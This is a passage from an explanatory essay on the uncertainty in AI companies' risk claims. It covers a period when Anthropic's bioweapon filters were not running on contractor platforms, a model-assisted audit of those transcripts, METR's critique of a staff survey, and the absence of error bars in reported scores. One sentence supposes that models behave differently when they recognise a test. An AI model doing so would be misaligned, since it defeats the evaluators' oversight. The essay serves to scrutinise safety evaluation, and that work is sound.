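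They suggest looking separately for errors of theory, model and calculation. In an AI test, a theoretical error might be assuming that models behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. A modelling error would be treating last year's traffic as representative of next year's. A calculation error can be as simple as a wrong entry, such as the rate for fabricated facts that OpenAI had to correct in its simulation study.

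A physics example illustrates both halves of the formula. Scientists had estimated the risk that a particle collider at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found one. The scientists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been alive to observe it. The corrected risk estimate was even lower than the original, so as far as anyone can tell, the conclusion was right despite the flaw.

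One objection to Ord and colleagues is that a flaw in an argument could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. They reply that when the estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that no argument is certain, so no risk could ever be acceptable. But several independent arguments are less likely to all be flawed than a single one, and the remaining doubt may be small enough for the stakes. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should accept the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, the overall estimate would still be about one in 10 million.

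### A gap in a published argument

Anthropic later found a flaw of this kind in its own work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's February risk report did not cover these platforms. However well the company had tested its filters, the results did not apply to these exchanges, because they never passed through the filters.

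To check whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from other deliberate attacks on the model (red-teaming). Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

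How reassuring this is depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 would catch. If it had an independent 80% chance of catching each one, it would miss two out of two 4% of the time. If the chance were 10%, it would miss 28 out of 28 about 5% of the time. The red-teaming transcripts need more attention, because Anthropic thought that someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors. Finding nothing in 30 of 378 gives a 95% upper bound on the harmful share of about 9%, or about 34 transcripts.

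Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but now thinks similar problems are more likely to exist elsewhere. It lowered its confidence in the February assessment and changed the risk from "very low" to "low". In the August report, it made a similar adjustment for misalignment. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" to allow for uncertainty. Both adjustments use the same reasoning as Ord and colleagues, but in words instead of numbers.

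### Checking one claim from a risk report

The February report also claims that there is a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. This claim specifies a model and a kind of harm but no rate. Outsiders can check it unusually closely thanks to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, including the questions in an important staff survey.

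Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the evidence came mainly from the survey. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, so each trial was one person's forecast. METR recommended that future surveys have more participants and that Anthropic describe how much access participants had to the model and for how long.

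Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest-risk option at first. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the end, 15 chose the lowest option and one never answered directly. If those 15 were a random sample of staff, the 95% upper bound on the share who would choose a higher option after such a follow-up would be 18%. With the first answers, the upper bound would be about 55%.

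Neither figure gives a useful upper limit on the risk from the model, because the lowest option was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it immediately and judged perfectly, the chance that the model could do the job could still have been 1% or 49%. Surveying more employees would not have narrowed that range. METR recommended adding a lower option, such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

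It is also doubtful that the survey could detect a dangerous model. METR's experiments with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work. The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see." Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could lower the estimate but hardly raise it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure in them.

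Two further steps lacked an adequate argument. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that models would automate it before, say, dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence. Anthropic also argued that risk was low because AI research was not fully automated. METR objected that AI could greatly accelerate research while people still chose its direction, for example if models ran and analysed all the experiments.

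METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field. Without this outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its reasoning seems sound for this harm, since other people would probably notice if a model automated a field of research. It would be much weaker for the nerve-agent claim, because someone who got help with a nerve agent would keep quiet about it.

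METR disclosed its review's limits. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and could have vetoed it, but removed nothing. Such disclosure is apparently unusual, since *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of evaluation reports, found that most omit the auditors' conflicts of interest and level of access. METR also wrote an updated review that accounted for corrections it expected from Anthropic, including one to the statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In it, METR withdrew two of its criticisms but still judged the evidence inadequate.

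### Missing explanations and missing error bars

Other critics have said that companies do not explain why their results imply safety. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged it to be just below the level at which it could meaningfully help novices make known biological threats, but did not explain why or what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison, and did not explain how the results supported its claim.

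The essay, on the website AI Lab Watch, also describes how much a score can depend on the number of attempts a company allows. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, giving the model one attempt at each task. When it later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. The models in the essay are now old, and Anthropic's 2026 risk reports set out their claims much more explicitly. In its updated review, which assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey, METR questioned whether the evidence on automated research supported the company's conclusion, but had no complaint about how the company presented that evidence.

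A separate complaint is that companies publish scores without any measure of uncertainty. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) includes a reply from Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee who was commenting on a blog, not speaking for the company. Sanders wrote that OpenAI measures error bars internally, and blamed their absence from publications on bad convention, laziness and the difficulty of writing for a worldwide audience. Sanders added that even the sample size can be ambiguous, for example when a model answers each of 150 questions ten times.

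This ambiguity is a reason to explain the error bars rather than leave them out. Suppose the model scores 70% on that test. If all 1,500 answers were independent, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, there would be only 150 independent results, and the standard error would be about 3.7 points. A company could publish both figures in one sentence. Readers could use them to judge how well the model might do on similar questions, but not whether a model that scores 70% could help someone build a weapon.
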